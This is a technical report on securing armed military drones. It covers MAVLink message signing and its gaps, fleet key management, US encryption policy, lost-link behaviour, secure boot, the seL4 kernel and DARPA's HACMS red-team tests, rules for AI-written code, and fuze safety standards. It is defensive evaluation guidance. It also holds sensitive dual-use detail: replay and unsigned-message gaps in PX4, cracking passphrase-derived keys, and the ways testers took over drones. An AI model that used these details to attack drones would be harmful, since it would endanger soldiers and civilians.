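MAVLink's signature is a tag made with a key that the ground station and the drone share, so unlike with an ordinary digital signature, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes the method as HMAC, a standard construction that hashes twice, but MAVLink hashes once, with the key at the front of the input. This simpler form has a known weakness if the sender reveals the entire hash, because an outsider can then calculate a valid hash for a longer version of the message. MAVLink sends only 48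 of the hash's 256 bits, too few for that calculation.

The time stamp counts in units of ten microseconds from the start of 2015 and must increase with every message on a link, so it also works as a counter. The drone rejects a message if its time stamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

Signing does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* also lists three kinds of message that the autopilot always accepts unsigned: reports on the state of the radio, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. The developers exempted them because the equipment that sends them may not support signing, and a drone that ignored a genuine collision warning would be dangerous. A designer who adapts PX4 for a weapon has to make sure that these messages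 cannot steer it somewhere dangerous.

PX4's replay protection also has a gap. PX4 saves the time stamp when someone loads a key and after an orderly shutdown. Most users switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so after a restart the saved value is usually from the day the key was loaded. Orders recorded at any time since then may look new. MAVLink's general guidance is to save the time stamp at least once a minute.

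MAVLink 2 signing is off by default in PX4. Even when a user turns it on, the drone accepts every message until someone has also loaded a key. A drone that "supports MAVLink 2 signing" may therefore still accept unsigned orders, so an evaluator needs to ask whether each delivered drone has signing switched on, holds a key, and rejects an unsigned order in a test.

### Why attackers go for keys

A 48-bit tag is short, since most modern systems use 128 bits, but guessing one is still impractical. There are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible tags, so an attacker who tries 1,000 a second needs about 8,900 years to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives data rates of 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second for the radio links that usually carry MAVLink. A signed message takes up at least 25 bytes, so even the fastest of these links can carry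 only about 1,250 guesses a second. At 1,000 tries a second, the chance of forging an order during an hour's flight is about one in 78 million.

An attacker can check a guessed signature only by sending it to the drone, so a faster computer does not help. But an attacker who has recorded a signed message can test candidate keys against it on their own computer, as fast as the hardware allows, and may find a weak key this way. A random 32-byte key has too many possible values to search, but MAVLink also permits a key made by hashing a typed phrase with SHA-256. There are about 209 billion phrases of eight lower-case letters, and a machine testing a billion a second would try them all in under four minutes.

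Keys, and mistakes in the software around them, are therefore better targets than tags. According to MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, developers who use the standard MAVLink library have to write their own code to store the key and time stamp, handle the message that sets a new key, and decide which unsigned messages to accept. An error in any of these can let an intruder in without having to guess a tag.

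### Keys for 10,000 drones

An enemy that captures a drone intact may be able to extract the key that authenticates its orders. A PX4 drone stores this key in a file on a removable memory card, and anyone who holds the card can read it. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research centre for space systems, publishes stricter model requirements for spacecraft, under which neither the onboard software nor any command from the ground can read out the keys. Hardware that meets these requirements can delay a captor, but a cautious planner assumes that the enemy will eventually get the key.

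If an army's 10,000 drones all share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can forge orders to the other 9,999, impersonate any of them to a ground station, and read any recorded traffic encrypted with that key. The army then has to replace the key on every remaining drone. Doing this by cable would take about 333 hours, assuming two minutes per drone, and drones in the air or in distant depots would have to wait. The army cannot broadcast a new key encrypted with the old one, because the enemy could decrypt it.

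Shared keys are nonetheless common on small drones. The SiK radios that often carry MAVLink use a single unchanging key across a whole network. MAVLink's documentation allows a separate signing key for each connection, although *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes signing as requiring all devices to share one. The standard libraries support one key per link, which the documentation describes as a choice of the libraries.

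If each drone has its own key, a captor can impersonate only the drone they captured, and the army can stop that by deleting one key from its ground stations. Storage is trivial, since 10,000 keys of 32 bytes fit into 320 kilobytes. But a ground station that holds all 10,000 keys is much more valuable to capture than a drone. The army can reduce that risk by giving each station only the keys of the drones it will fly that day, but then a station that hands a drone to another must also pass on the drone's key.

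Digital signatures avoid much of this problem because a captured drone holds only the public key, but they are longer than tags. A common type takes 64 bytes, or about 27 milliseconds on a 19.2-kilobit link. The United States standard for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers requires about 2,400 to 4,600 bytes, or one to two seconds on the same link. That delay is acceptable for a launch order but not for steering. A sensible compromise is to sign one message at the start of a flight to set up a temporary key, then use short tags with that key for the rest of the flight.

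| Arrangement | What one captured drone gives the enemy | What the owner has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole fleet | Valid orders to the other 9,999 drones | Replace the key on 9,999 drones | Every loss endangers the fleet |
| One key per drone | The identity of that drone | Delete one key from the ground stations | Stations hold many keys, and a group order needs a tag for each drone |
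| Private key in the station, public key in the drones | Nothing that helps to forge orders | Strike one drone off the list | Long signatures, and a stolen station key is valid for every drone that trusts it |

Swarms complicate the choice because drones that communicate with one another usually need a shared key. Key managers can limit the damage from a captured drone by arranging the drones as the leaves of a tree. Each branching point has its own key, and the key at the root is shared by the whole group. A drone holds its own key and the key of every branching point on its path to the root, including the root's. With two branches at each point, 14 levels are enough for 10,000 drones, because 2^14 is 16,384. When the enemy captures a drone, the owner replaces the 14 keys that it shared with others and sends each new key encrypted under keys that the captured drone never held. This takes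 at most 27 short radio messages, compared with 9,999 to send a new group key to each remaining drone separately. Drones that are out of contact miss the change, and until they receive it they will accept orders from anyone who has the old key.

Changing keys by radio also makes the key-changing message the most valuable order an intruder could forge. Different versions of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describe different rules for accepting that message. In one version, a drone accepts a new key only over a USB cable. In another, it accepts one over any link, provided that the message carries a valid tag made with the current key and the motors are off. The USB rule leaves the owner unable to cancel a key on a drone that is already at the front. The any-link rule lets a thief who has the current key replace it before the owner does. Under that rule, a drone without a key also accepts the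 first one that reaches it, so the owner has to load one before the drone leaves the workshop. A designer can give each drone a second key that serves only to authenticate key changes, so that the owner can replace a stolen key by radio but a thief who has only the current key can't.

An army can cancel the keys of a captured drone only if it knows which drone was captured and by whom. A force that loses dozens of cheap drones a day cannot tell which ones burned and which fell intact into a field. Keys that expire after a day or a single mission are therefore more dependable than keys that someone has to cancel, but a unit cut off from resupply cannot use its own drones once their keys expire.

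### Government-certified and commercial encryption

The United States has two approved ways to protect classified links. The older one uses equipment that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies as "Type 1". According to *NSA Type 1 Encryption*, by the defence electronics maker Curtiss-Wright, these products contain NSA-approved algorithms, some classified and some public, and export rules restrict who may have them. Since some of the algorithms are public, the advantage of Type 1 comes largely from scrutiny of the device and control over its keys.

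The commercial route combines ordinary products. For traffic between sites over an untrusted network, NSA's *Capability Packages* describe two nested, independent encryption tunnels, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The two layers of processing that each message then goes through are harder to fit into a small airframe than into an office.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI S-4660.04* (2011), a once-secret instruction, requires drone control links to use encryption that meets a federal standard, and those of armed drones to use the stricter Type 1 encryption. It also requires the NSA to approve the control-link products and generate the keys. A later edition may have changed these rules.

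Cryptographic certification is poorly suited to drones that a force expects to lose. In *Cybersecurity for unmanned systems*, Yen, Smigal and colleagues (2017) complained of long and costly approval for cryptographic products and key management, on top of the tight limits on size, weight and power in small vehicles. Accounting for sensitive equipment is a further burden. One answer is a middle category of device, such as the Type 1 encryptor that General Dynamics Mission Systems advertises in *Approved Data and Comms Protection for Unmanned Systems* as having reduced handling and accountability requirements for high-risk environments.

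CNSSP-28, "Cybersecurity of Unmanned National Security Systems", is a policy from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for military and intelligence systems. By law, these systems include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The policy sets minimum criteria for operating unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Data Security in Unmanned Operations Considerations and Solutions*, a sponsored page. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy* calls it one of the main guides for designers. Curtiss-Wright, which reproduces the article, adds that CNSSP-28 calls for encryption on all command and control links and that much of it refers readers to other policies.

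These summaries mention encryption but not authentication. The policy may well cover both, since approved military equipment commonly provides them together, but a requirement for encryption alone would leave the gap that *MAVSec* found. An older edition of the CNSS satellite policy is clearer. It required NSA-approved cryptography to "encrypt and authenticate" the command uplinks of certain commercial and foreign satellites. A drone requirement should also specify both.

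The status of CNSSP-28 is uncertain. On 12 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee and gave it 90 days to review all its policies, then another 90 days to rescind or harmonize those it selected. The second deadline falls on 9 December if the review ended on the last permitted day, 10 September. The memorandum does not mention CNSSP-28, and no public decision on it had appeared by late November. Designers can treat it as in force until the committee announces otherwise. If the committee rescinds it, some protection remains, because the memorandum makes CNSSP-15 the commercial cryptographic standard for national security systems and generally makes the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology the minimum. However, CNSSP-15 covers the choice of algorithms, not the particular problems of vehicles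 that operate alone.

The Pentagon has loosened its rules for small drones, which weigh up to 55 pounds. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) lets colonels authorize these drones for operation and directs that they should not have to meet "legacy" communications requirements that raise cost and slow delivery. The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) accepts that buying networked drones quickly and in bulk increases cybersecurity risk. Under this guidance, a drone needs no formal security authorization if it, its controller and its viewing screens form a "closed loop" that never connects to the military's main network. Commanders must ensure that the drone's data "is protected", but the guidance sets no standard for that protection.

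Keeping the loop closed protects the Army's network from an infected drone, but it does not stop an enemy from attacking the drone directly by radio. Neither document mentions encryption or exempts small drones from CNSSP-28, so a colonel who approves a drone with an unencrypted command link may be acting within the new authority but violating the older policy.

### When the link is lost

Authentication cannot keep a link open. An enemy with a strong enough jammer can cut the link and thereby choose when a drone's lost-link behaviour begins, so that behaviour needs as much thought as the orders themselves.

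Returning to base after losing the control link suits civil drones, and *UAS Cybersecurity*, from the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommends setting a return point beforehand. Over a battlefield, the return flight may bring a live warhead back over friendly troops or show the enemy where the launch site is. It also depends on navigation, which an attacker can mislead. The unnamed Iranian engineer who claimed to have captured the RQ-170 described cutting the drone's link and then sending it false satellite signals.

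If the link is jammed, landing at once ends the flight predictably but may deliver an intact weapon to the people who jammed it. Loitering gives the link time to recover, but it uses fuel, exposes the weapon to air defences, and requires another response when the fuel runs low. Continuing the mission denies the jammer any benefit, which is a major reason for building autonomous weapons, but the commander can no longer call the weapon off if the target turns out to be a school or the enemy unit surrenders. Curtiss-Wright advises more generally that an unmanned system without communications may have to keep operating with far fewer functions.

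The best response to a lost link can change during a flight. A drone that loses its link before receiving an attack order can go home, while one that has a valid order and is seconds from its target may do less harm by finishing the attack. The drone also has to recognize that the link is lost. If it counts any incoming signal as contact, an intruder can keep it waiting for orders that will never come, and if any bad signal triggers its lost-link routine, an intruder can set the routine off with noise. A drone should therefore judge whether the link is lost only by the time since its last authenticated message.

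The 2023 edition of the Directive has no explicit rule for a lost link, although it lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. Under its general rule, a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's limits must terminate the engagement or obtain operator input, and loitering until contact returns is one way to obtain that input. A weapon that can finish within its limits may do so without a link, so the Directive permits all four responses. Its ethical principles for AI weigh against operating without a link, since they call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Operators cannot do that to a weapon they cannot reach, so the weapon would have to detect the fault and stop by itself.

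Those who write a weapon's specification can fill the gap by requiring that losing the link never gives the weapon more freedom than it had before. For semi-autonomous drones, this would restore the 2012 edition's ban on choosing new targets once the link is lost.

### Fiber-optic control and onboard target selection

Some drones avoid radio by unwinding a thin optical fiber behind them as they fly, through which the pilot sends orders and receives video. Jammers have no effect on the fiber, and nobody can forge an order from a distance. Satellite spoofing also matters less, because the pilot steers by the camera. To take control, an attacker would have to go through the pilot's equipment, the software loaded before take-off or the drone itself. An enemy who finds the fiber on the ground may also be able to follow it to the pilot.

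Drones controlled over optical fiber still need a lost-link response, because the fiber can snag or snap. If they fall back on a radio, it needs to authenticate commands too, even if it is only for emergencies. Otherwise, an enemy could break the fiber and send the drone commands by radio.

The Directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives wire-guided ones as an example. A fiber-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way into its target appears to fit that exclusion. If software guides the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the requirements for cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures apply.

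A drone that selects its own targets needs no orders during the attack, so there are no orders to jam or forge at that stage. However, an intruder can alter the target types, search area or time limit loaded before launch, and the rightful owner may then have no way to intervene. An enemy can also mislead the drone's sensors with decoys or false navigation signals.

The owner can keep the ability to call off an attack after launch by having the drone refuse every message except an authenticated abort order, for which it holds a separate key. An enemy who steals that key can make the drone abandon its attack, much as a jammer can with many ordinary drones, but cannot give it a new target.

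## Building and testing software that resists takeover

A drone's software checks the tags and signatures on incoming orders. An intruder who replaces that software, or exploits an error in it, can make the drone carry out unauthorized orders without learning a key.

### Signed firmware and secure startup

Firmware signing guards against an enemy replacing the drone's software. The developer computes a hash of the finished program and signs the hash with a private key. Changing even one byte of the program changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. The drone checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures, so capturing a drone does not let the enemy sign software.

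The program that performs this check also has to be genuine. Secure startup, often called secure boot, therefore begins with something nobody can rewrite:

1. At power-on, the drone's processor runs a small program that the chip maker built permanently into the hardware.
2. That program reads the owner's public key, or a hash of it, from memory that the factory could write only once.
3. It checks the signature on the boot loader, the short program that loads everything else, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
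4. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the flight software and the data it depends on, such as the model that recognizes targets.

If a check fails, the drone refuses to start or loads a spare copy that passes. An error in the permanent program is especially serious because no update can correct it.

An old software release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could try to install it. Designers can store in the drone's memory a version counter that can only increase, and have the drone reject any release with a lower number. An owner who needs to go back to an older release then has to sign it again with a higher number.

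A valid signature shows who approved the software, but not that it is free of errors. Secure startup checks programs only as they load, so an attacker can still exploit an error in a program once it is running. Restarting the drone usually clears the attacker's code, but the error remains. Secure startup also doesn't stop a captor from replacing the flight computer. Russian workshops reportedly change the software on captured Vampire bombers, and signed firmware would hinder them only if they kept the original electronics.

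### Separating components and proving the core correct

Many drones run flight control, radio, camera and navigation as one large program, or as several programs that can access one another's memory. An error in the camera software can then expose everything else. Designers can avoid this by giving each component its own memory and allowing only a few fixed channels between them. In an armed drone, the camera component might send the positions of objects to the mission software but have no channel to the flight controls or the fuze. An intruder who took over the camera could then send false positions but not an arming signal.

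The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. A single mistake there can break all of it, so the kernel is the part most worth checking exhaustively. Testing can try only some possible inputs, but formal verification produces a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification for every input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), it has about 10,000 lines of C code and some 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 more proving it correct, and another nine improving the tools. Sending a message between components takes 227 processor cycles, about 10 percent more than the 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

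The developers also proved that seL4 enforces access rules. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two main properties. Authority confinement means that no component can gain more permissions than the designers' policy allows, and integrity means that no component can change data unless the policy permits it. A third proof covers confidentiality, which prevents a component from learning another's data without permission.

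### What HACMS tested

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested these ideas on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The vehicles were a small quadcopter, trucks, a ground robot and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

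DARPA hired a Red Team of professional penetration testers to attack the vehicles. For the baseline test they had six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the drone themselves. In 2013 they also gained enough control of the Little Bird that they could have crashed it or diverted it wherever they chose.

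For the first rebuild, the researchers replaced the quadcopter's open-source autopilot with new software, most of it written in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the drone would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. The rebuilt drone kept nearly all of its functions, though only about 80 percent of its satellite-guided waypoint navigation. The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time could not break in by radio.

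The next test was harder because the researchers deliberately included software they did not trust. They added a second computer running seL4, with the ground-station link in one partition and an ordinary Linux system with camera software in another. The Red Team began with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already hacked the camera. After six weeks it had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from on board during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight functions.

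Rogue camera software attacked the Little Bird's mission computer during a flight near Mesa, Arizona, on 9 February 2017, as did a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course without the safety pilot touching the controls. By then the software also included a verified monitor that overrode other functions if the aircraft was about to leave its permitted area.

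Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes an April 2017 demonstration that compared unverified and verified versions of a quadcopter. On the unverified version, attackers entered the camera software, reached the keys, locked out the operator and landed the quadcopter in mock hostile territory. The same attack could not reach the keys on the verified version. The attackers did crash its Linux system, but the operator restarted it within seconds. The demonstration was staged, with a known flaw in the unverified version, so it mainly illustrates the results of earlier tests.

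People who ran or worked on HACMS wrote all of these accounts and had reason to present it favourably, but they also published the quadcopter's code, so outsiders can check some of their claims. The comparison is persuasive because the attackers started with more access to the rebuilt vehicles than to the originals, yet succeeded only against the originals.

### How much of the code was verified

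Only a small fraction of the quadcopter's code was fully proved, so calling the result a "formally verified drone" is misleading. After the first rebuild, it had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code, a label that covers several levels of confidence. The researchers later added Linux, which has millions of lines that they did not verify. They carefully chose which code to prove fully, since the rest of the mission computer's security depended on it.

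| Part of the quadcopter's mission computer | Basis for confidence |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification |
| Encryption, decryption and message handling | Ivory, which prevents memory errors but not every error of logic |
| Radio and data-bus drivers | Handwritten C code |
| Linux and the camera software | None: the designers assumed that attackers could control them |

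The proofs also depend on assumptions that matter a great deal for a weapon:

- **Hardware.** The HACMS researchers assumed that it was correct and that attackers had no physical access. An enemy who captures a drone has both the hardware and time to study it.
- **Cryptography.** The quadcopter's security depended on strong, correctly written encryption. The researchers excluded jamming.
- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof does not rule out a component inferring secrets from how long operations take.
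- **Configuration.** The researchers proved that the startup program sets the right permissions in a precise model of it, but not in the code that runs. The final step, from the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument.
- **The tools.** The program that checks the proof must itself be correct, as Heiser (2020) notes.

Software with a valid proof can still contain errors if the proof rests on a mistaken assumption. Fisher and colleagues cite CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs in various products, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified section and in the hardware description the proof relied on. They found none in its verified core after about six years of processor time.

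Autonomous weapons must also recognize targets, a problem the HACMS vehicles hardly faced. A designer can specify exactly when a drone may accept an order, but nobody has an equally exact specification of what an enemy tank looks like from every angle. Separation can stop a corrupted target-recognition model from directly flying the drone or arming the warhead, but not from labelling a bus as a tank. If the mission software acts on that label, the intruder has chosen the target. Designers can have a trusted component reject targets outside the permitted area or time, but a false target inside those limits would pass. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges more generally that returns diminish when security depends on too many components or on components that are too large.

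### From HACMS to 2026

Toward the end of HACMS, its researchers studied how to apply the methods to small ground robots, networked weapons, satellites and other military systems. Some studies included a working trial, but others ended with a report. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress later directed the Pentagon to study the HACMS tools.

In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and challenged participants to steal it. They failed, according to the seL4 project, which maintains the kernel. This was a useful test by people outside the program, although they had less time and preparation than the Red Team. Attackers' tools, including AI, have improved since then.

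Several defence forces use the kernel in a secure communications device built by the Australian company Penten, according to UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems*. This shows that armed forces will buy equipment based on a verified kernel, but a communications device does not have to protect a warhead or choose a target.

Official policy has not caught up with the research. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues hoped military agencies would begin to require proofs of correctness when buying systems. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, covers most Pentagon software. The evidence it requires from developers includes code analysis, penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Its list of required evidence does not mention formal proofs. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military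 Systems* argues that the technology to minimize exploitable flaws already exists, and still cites HACMS as its proof of concept.

Adoption has been slow partly because specialists are scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. They also advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. For an army that already owns thousands of drones, isolating the old software in a partition and rebuilding only the critical parts is more practical, as Boeing did with the Little Bird.

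### Testing with an attack team

A reviewer cannot judge a drone's defences from its documentation alone. The Department of Defense's (2025) guidance on testing autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing, in which testers act as the enemy. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches a less trusted component and intervenes if that component crosses a limit. The Little Bird's area monitor was an example of runtime assurance.

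The attack team should be independent of the developers and should start with extensive access. Giving testers the source code saves them weeks of reverse engineering and shows whether the design still holds once an enemy knows how it works. Giving them control of one component shows whether an intrusion there can spread to the rest of the system. Reviewers can use the four classes of adversary to decide what other access to request, including access that HACMS did not test.

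| Adversary's access | What to give the attack team | Coverage in HACMS |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the link | Radio range, source code and design documents | Tested repeatedly; jamming excluded |
| Reaches the software supply | Control of a component, a maintenance drive and the system that builds updates | Component and maintenance drive tested |
| Holds the hardware | Several intact drones and a laboratory | Excluded |
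| Holds valid authority | An operator's login and ground station | The area monitor would limit the damage, but authenticated orders still work |

Tests should also include the people and equipment around the drone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for operational cyber tests with representative users in a realistic environment. That environment may include firmware, maintainers, network administrators and the help desk. The malware at Creech Air Force Base spread on approved portable drives, a route that a test of the aircraft alone could easily have missed.

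A security test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the software is secure. Suppose a drone has ten exploitable flaws and the testers have a one-in-ten chance of finding each. If those chances are independent, the testers will miss all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). An enemy with more time, or with an idea the testers lacked, might find one of the flaws and need no others. A second team of testers reduces the risk, but by less than this calculation suggests if both teams use the same methods.

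A red team's failure to find flaws is stronger evidence of security when the team has proved that it can find them. The HACMS Red Team broke into the original vehicles under similar conditions before failing against the rebuilt ones. Without such a baseline, a reviewer can have someone plant known flaws in a copy of the software and see how many the team finds. The test report should also state how long the team worked, what access it had, what it tried and what the rules prohibited.

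Each update needs new tests because even a small change can introduce an error or open a channel between components. Proofs apply only to the code that the developers proved, but automated tools can rerun them after a change and find the steps that no longer hold. Developers cannot repeat a six-week test attack after every weekly update. A workable rule is to run automated tests on every release, recall the attack team whenever the kernel, the cryptography or the permitted channels change, and repeat the full exercise at fixed intervals.

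The September instruction takes a similar approach. It calls for continuous or periodic adversarial testing of running applications, source code repositories, and the automated systems that build and deliver software. Because automated checks provide only part of the evidence, it also requires periodic, independent government tests. It refers to the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February, for the testing procedures.

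### Rules for code written by AI

The instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats the code it generates as "unverified input". Developers remain accountable for that code and must put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as handwritten code. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software, so that investigators can trace the affected code if a model is found to produce a particular flaw.

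These rules are a sensible minimum for a weapon, but they leave several decisions to the people who apply them, including which functions count as safety-critical. Camera software might not qualify on a drone that takes photographs, but on an autonomous weapon it may determine what the weapon attacks. A specification for such a weapon should therefore classify target recognition as critical, along with authentication, flight control and arming.

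The instruction also does not require the approver to be independent of the team that requested the change, or limit how many changes one person may approve in a day. A reviewer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes may comply with the instruction without understanding them. Weapon specifications can close this gap by naming a qualified reviewer from outside the development team. They can also require that someone other than the AI that wrote the code design its tests, since one misunderstanding could otherwise produce both a faulty function and a test that it passes.

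Software developed with research or prototype funding is exempt from the rules until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then the code already exists, and there may be no record of which AI model wrote it. An evaluator of a drone that went quickly from prototype to the front line should therefore ask for that record early.

### Who holds the signing key

The instruction requires a build process that protects software from tampering "during its creation and distribution" and produces a verifiable record of its origin. It does not require secure startup on the finished device or specify who should hold the keys used to sign updates. Who holds those keys matters at least as much as any technical check, because anyone with a signing key can change the software on every vehicle that accepts updates signed with it.

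If only the manufacturer holds the signing key, it can correct faults quickly, but it can also disable or alter an army's drones without asking. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rules out that power for military AI systems. Foreign buyers face the same problem with a manufacturer that may have to obey its own government. If only the armed forces hold the key, they have full control, but they need engineers who can judge the software they sign.

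It is usually safer for the drone to accept an update only if both the manufacturer and the military service have signed it, because a thief or a corrupt employee on one side then cannot install one alone. Waiting for two signatures causes delay, which makes it harder to meet the Directive's requirement for fast reprogramming. An owner can reduce the delay by keeping authorized signers on call and by agreeing in advance which emergency changes one party may sign alone, such as an update that only removes functions.

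Storing a key in a secure hardware module prevents anyone from copying it, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module may still be able to request signatures. An automated system with permission to release updates, such as an AI agent, may be able to do the same. Intruders can also tamper with software before it is signed. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, they planted code in a software company's build system, and the company signed the resulting software and distributed it to thousands of customers. One defence is to use reproducible builds, in which two separate teams build the update from the same source code, and to sign the update only if the results are identical. The September instruction lists support for reproducible builds among the factors to consider when choosing third-party software.

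Owners also need a way to replace a stolen signing key. The factory stores the public key that starts the chain of checks in memory that it can write only once. If it stored just one key, the owner cannot remove that key from drones already in service, and the thief can keep signing updates that those drones will accept. Factories can avoid this by storing several public keys and giving the owner a way to permanently disable any of them. The matching private keys can be kept in different places so that they are less likely to be stolen together.

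## Keeping the warhead safe until the weapon has been launched

Soldiers store, carry and load armed drones long before anyone orders an attack, and a warhead that exploded during any of these steps could kill them. The safe-and-arm device, a part of the fuze, prevents this by physically blocking detonation until the fuze has detected conditions that normally occur only in a launch. At best, the device stops an intruder from using the weapon only while the weapon is on the ground, and on small drones it may not stop one even then.

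### Two independent safety features

*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) explains that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that their warheads were prone to exploding unintentionally. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent "environments", meaning physical conditions that the fuze can sense. When fired, for example, an artillery shell undergoes violent acceleration and then rapid spin. One safety feature releases only under the acceleration and another only under the spin. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but no spin, so it stays safe.

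*MIL-STD-1316F* (2017), the US Department of Defense's current standard for fuze design, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features. Each must be able to prevent unintended arming by itself, and a different physical condition must release each one. At least one of those conditions must arise only after the launch has begun. The fuze then delays arming until the weapon reaches the safe separation distance, at which an explosion would no longer pose an unacceptable danger to the people who launched it.

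The NATO counterpart is STANAG 4187, which the alliance issued in June 2022 (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*). While revision F of the American standard was still a draft, Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, wrote that it would include the NATO requirements of the time and add others. He expected a later NATO edition to replace the American standard eventually, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had begun work on revision G.

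The definition of "armed" depends on the fuze's design. Some fuzes have a barrier between a small, sensitive starting charge and the rest of the explosive. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, quotes the definition for this type, under which the fuze is armed once the barrier would fail to stop the explosion in 0.5 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. Other fuzes have no barrier and instead keep the firing energy away from the starting charge. They are armed once the available energy reaches the highest level the charge can reliably withstand. Under both definitions, a fuze counts as armed well before it would work reliably.

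### Permitted failure rates

Redington lists the highest failure probabilities that MIL-STD-1316 allows for launched munitions.

| Stage | Unintended arming | Unintended explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After launch begins, before the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After it leaves the tube, before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

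The limits on arming loosen as the munition moves away from its crew. They are strictest before launch, when a munition may spend years in depots and trucks near people who don't expect an explosion. The limits also seem to have been stable for a long time. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E* from 1998, has the same figures for the period before launch and for arming inside the tube.

Small failure rates still matter for weapons bought in bulk. If an army launched 300,000 drones whose fuzes only just met the last limit on arming, about 300 would arm too close to the people who launched them. Most of those would probably not explode, because arming only removes the block on detonation.

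### Why the features must be independent

Nobody can test enough fuzes to observe a one-in-a-million failure with confidence, so engineers calculate the rate with a fault tree, a diagram of the faults that would have to occur for the fuze to arm by accident. If two independent features each fail once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A safety feature is more likely to fail when any one of several faults can defeat it. Suppose a feature fails if either its sensor or its lock fails, and each fails once in 2,000 times. The chance that the feature fails is the sum of those two chances minus the chance that both fail, or just under one in 1,000.

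The multiplication is valid only if no single cause can defeat both features. Janow gives the example of heat, which can make two components fail at once even if they fail in different ways. Suppose a fire or design error disables both features once in 100,000 times. That is a hundred times rarer than a fault in either feature, but it raises the combined failure rate from one in a million to about 11 in a million, 11 times the limit before launch. Adding a third feature with the same weakness would barely help.

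Some common causes are hard to foresee. Redington, drawing on 40 years of experience, describes certified components that failed because somebody had marked them "pass". He adds that most unexpected failures involve people, and that a design's safety depends on how good the assumptions in its analysis are. Reviewers also ask for "subverted safety testing", in which testers deliberately defeat one safety feature to see whether the others still protect the munition.

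Under guidance from the Army Fuze Safety Review Board, the independent panel that approves the Army's fuze designs, analysts assume that the chance of software or a microprocessor failing is about 100 percent. They therefore don't have to trace every path through a complicated program, but the software adds nothing to the fuze's calculated safety. If one of two safety features depends entirely on software and the other fails once in a thousand times, the fuze is calculated to fail at the same rate, which is 1,000 times the limit before launch. To pass, the design needs enough protection from features that do not depend on the software.

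### Why small drones strain the rule

A small drone takes off gently and does not spin like a shell. It vibrates, tilts and gains height, but so does a drone in a truck on a mountain road. Speed and acceleration would not give a designer two independent conditions either, because one follows from the other. Designers therefore look to sensors that measure flight in other ways, or to software signals, such as a message from the flight computer that the drone has taken off.

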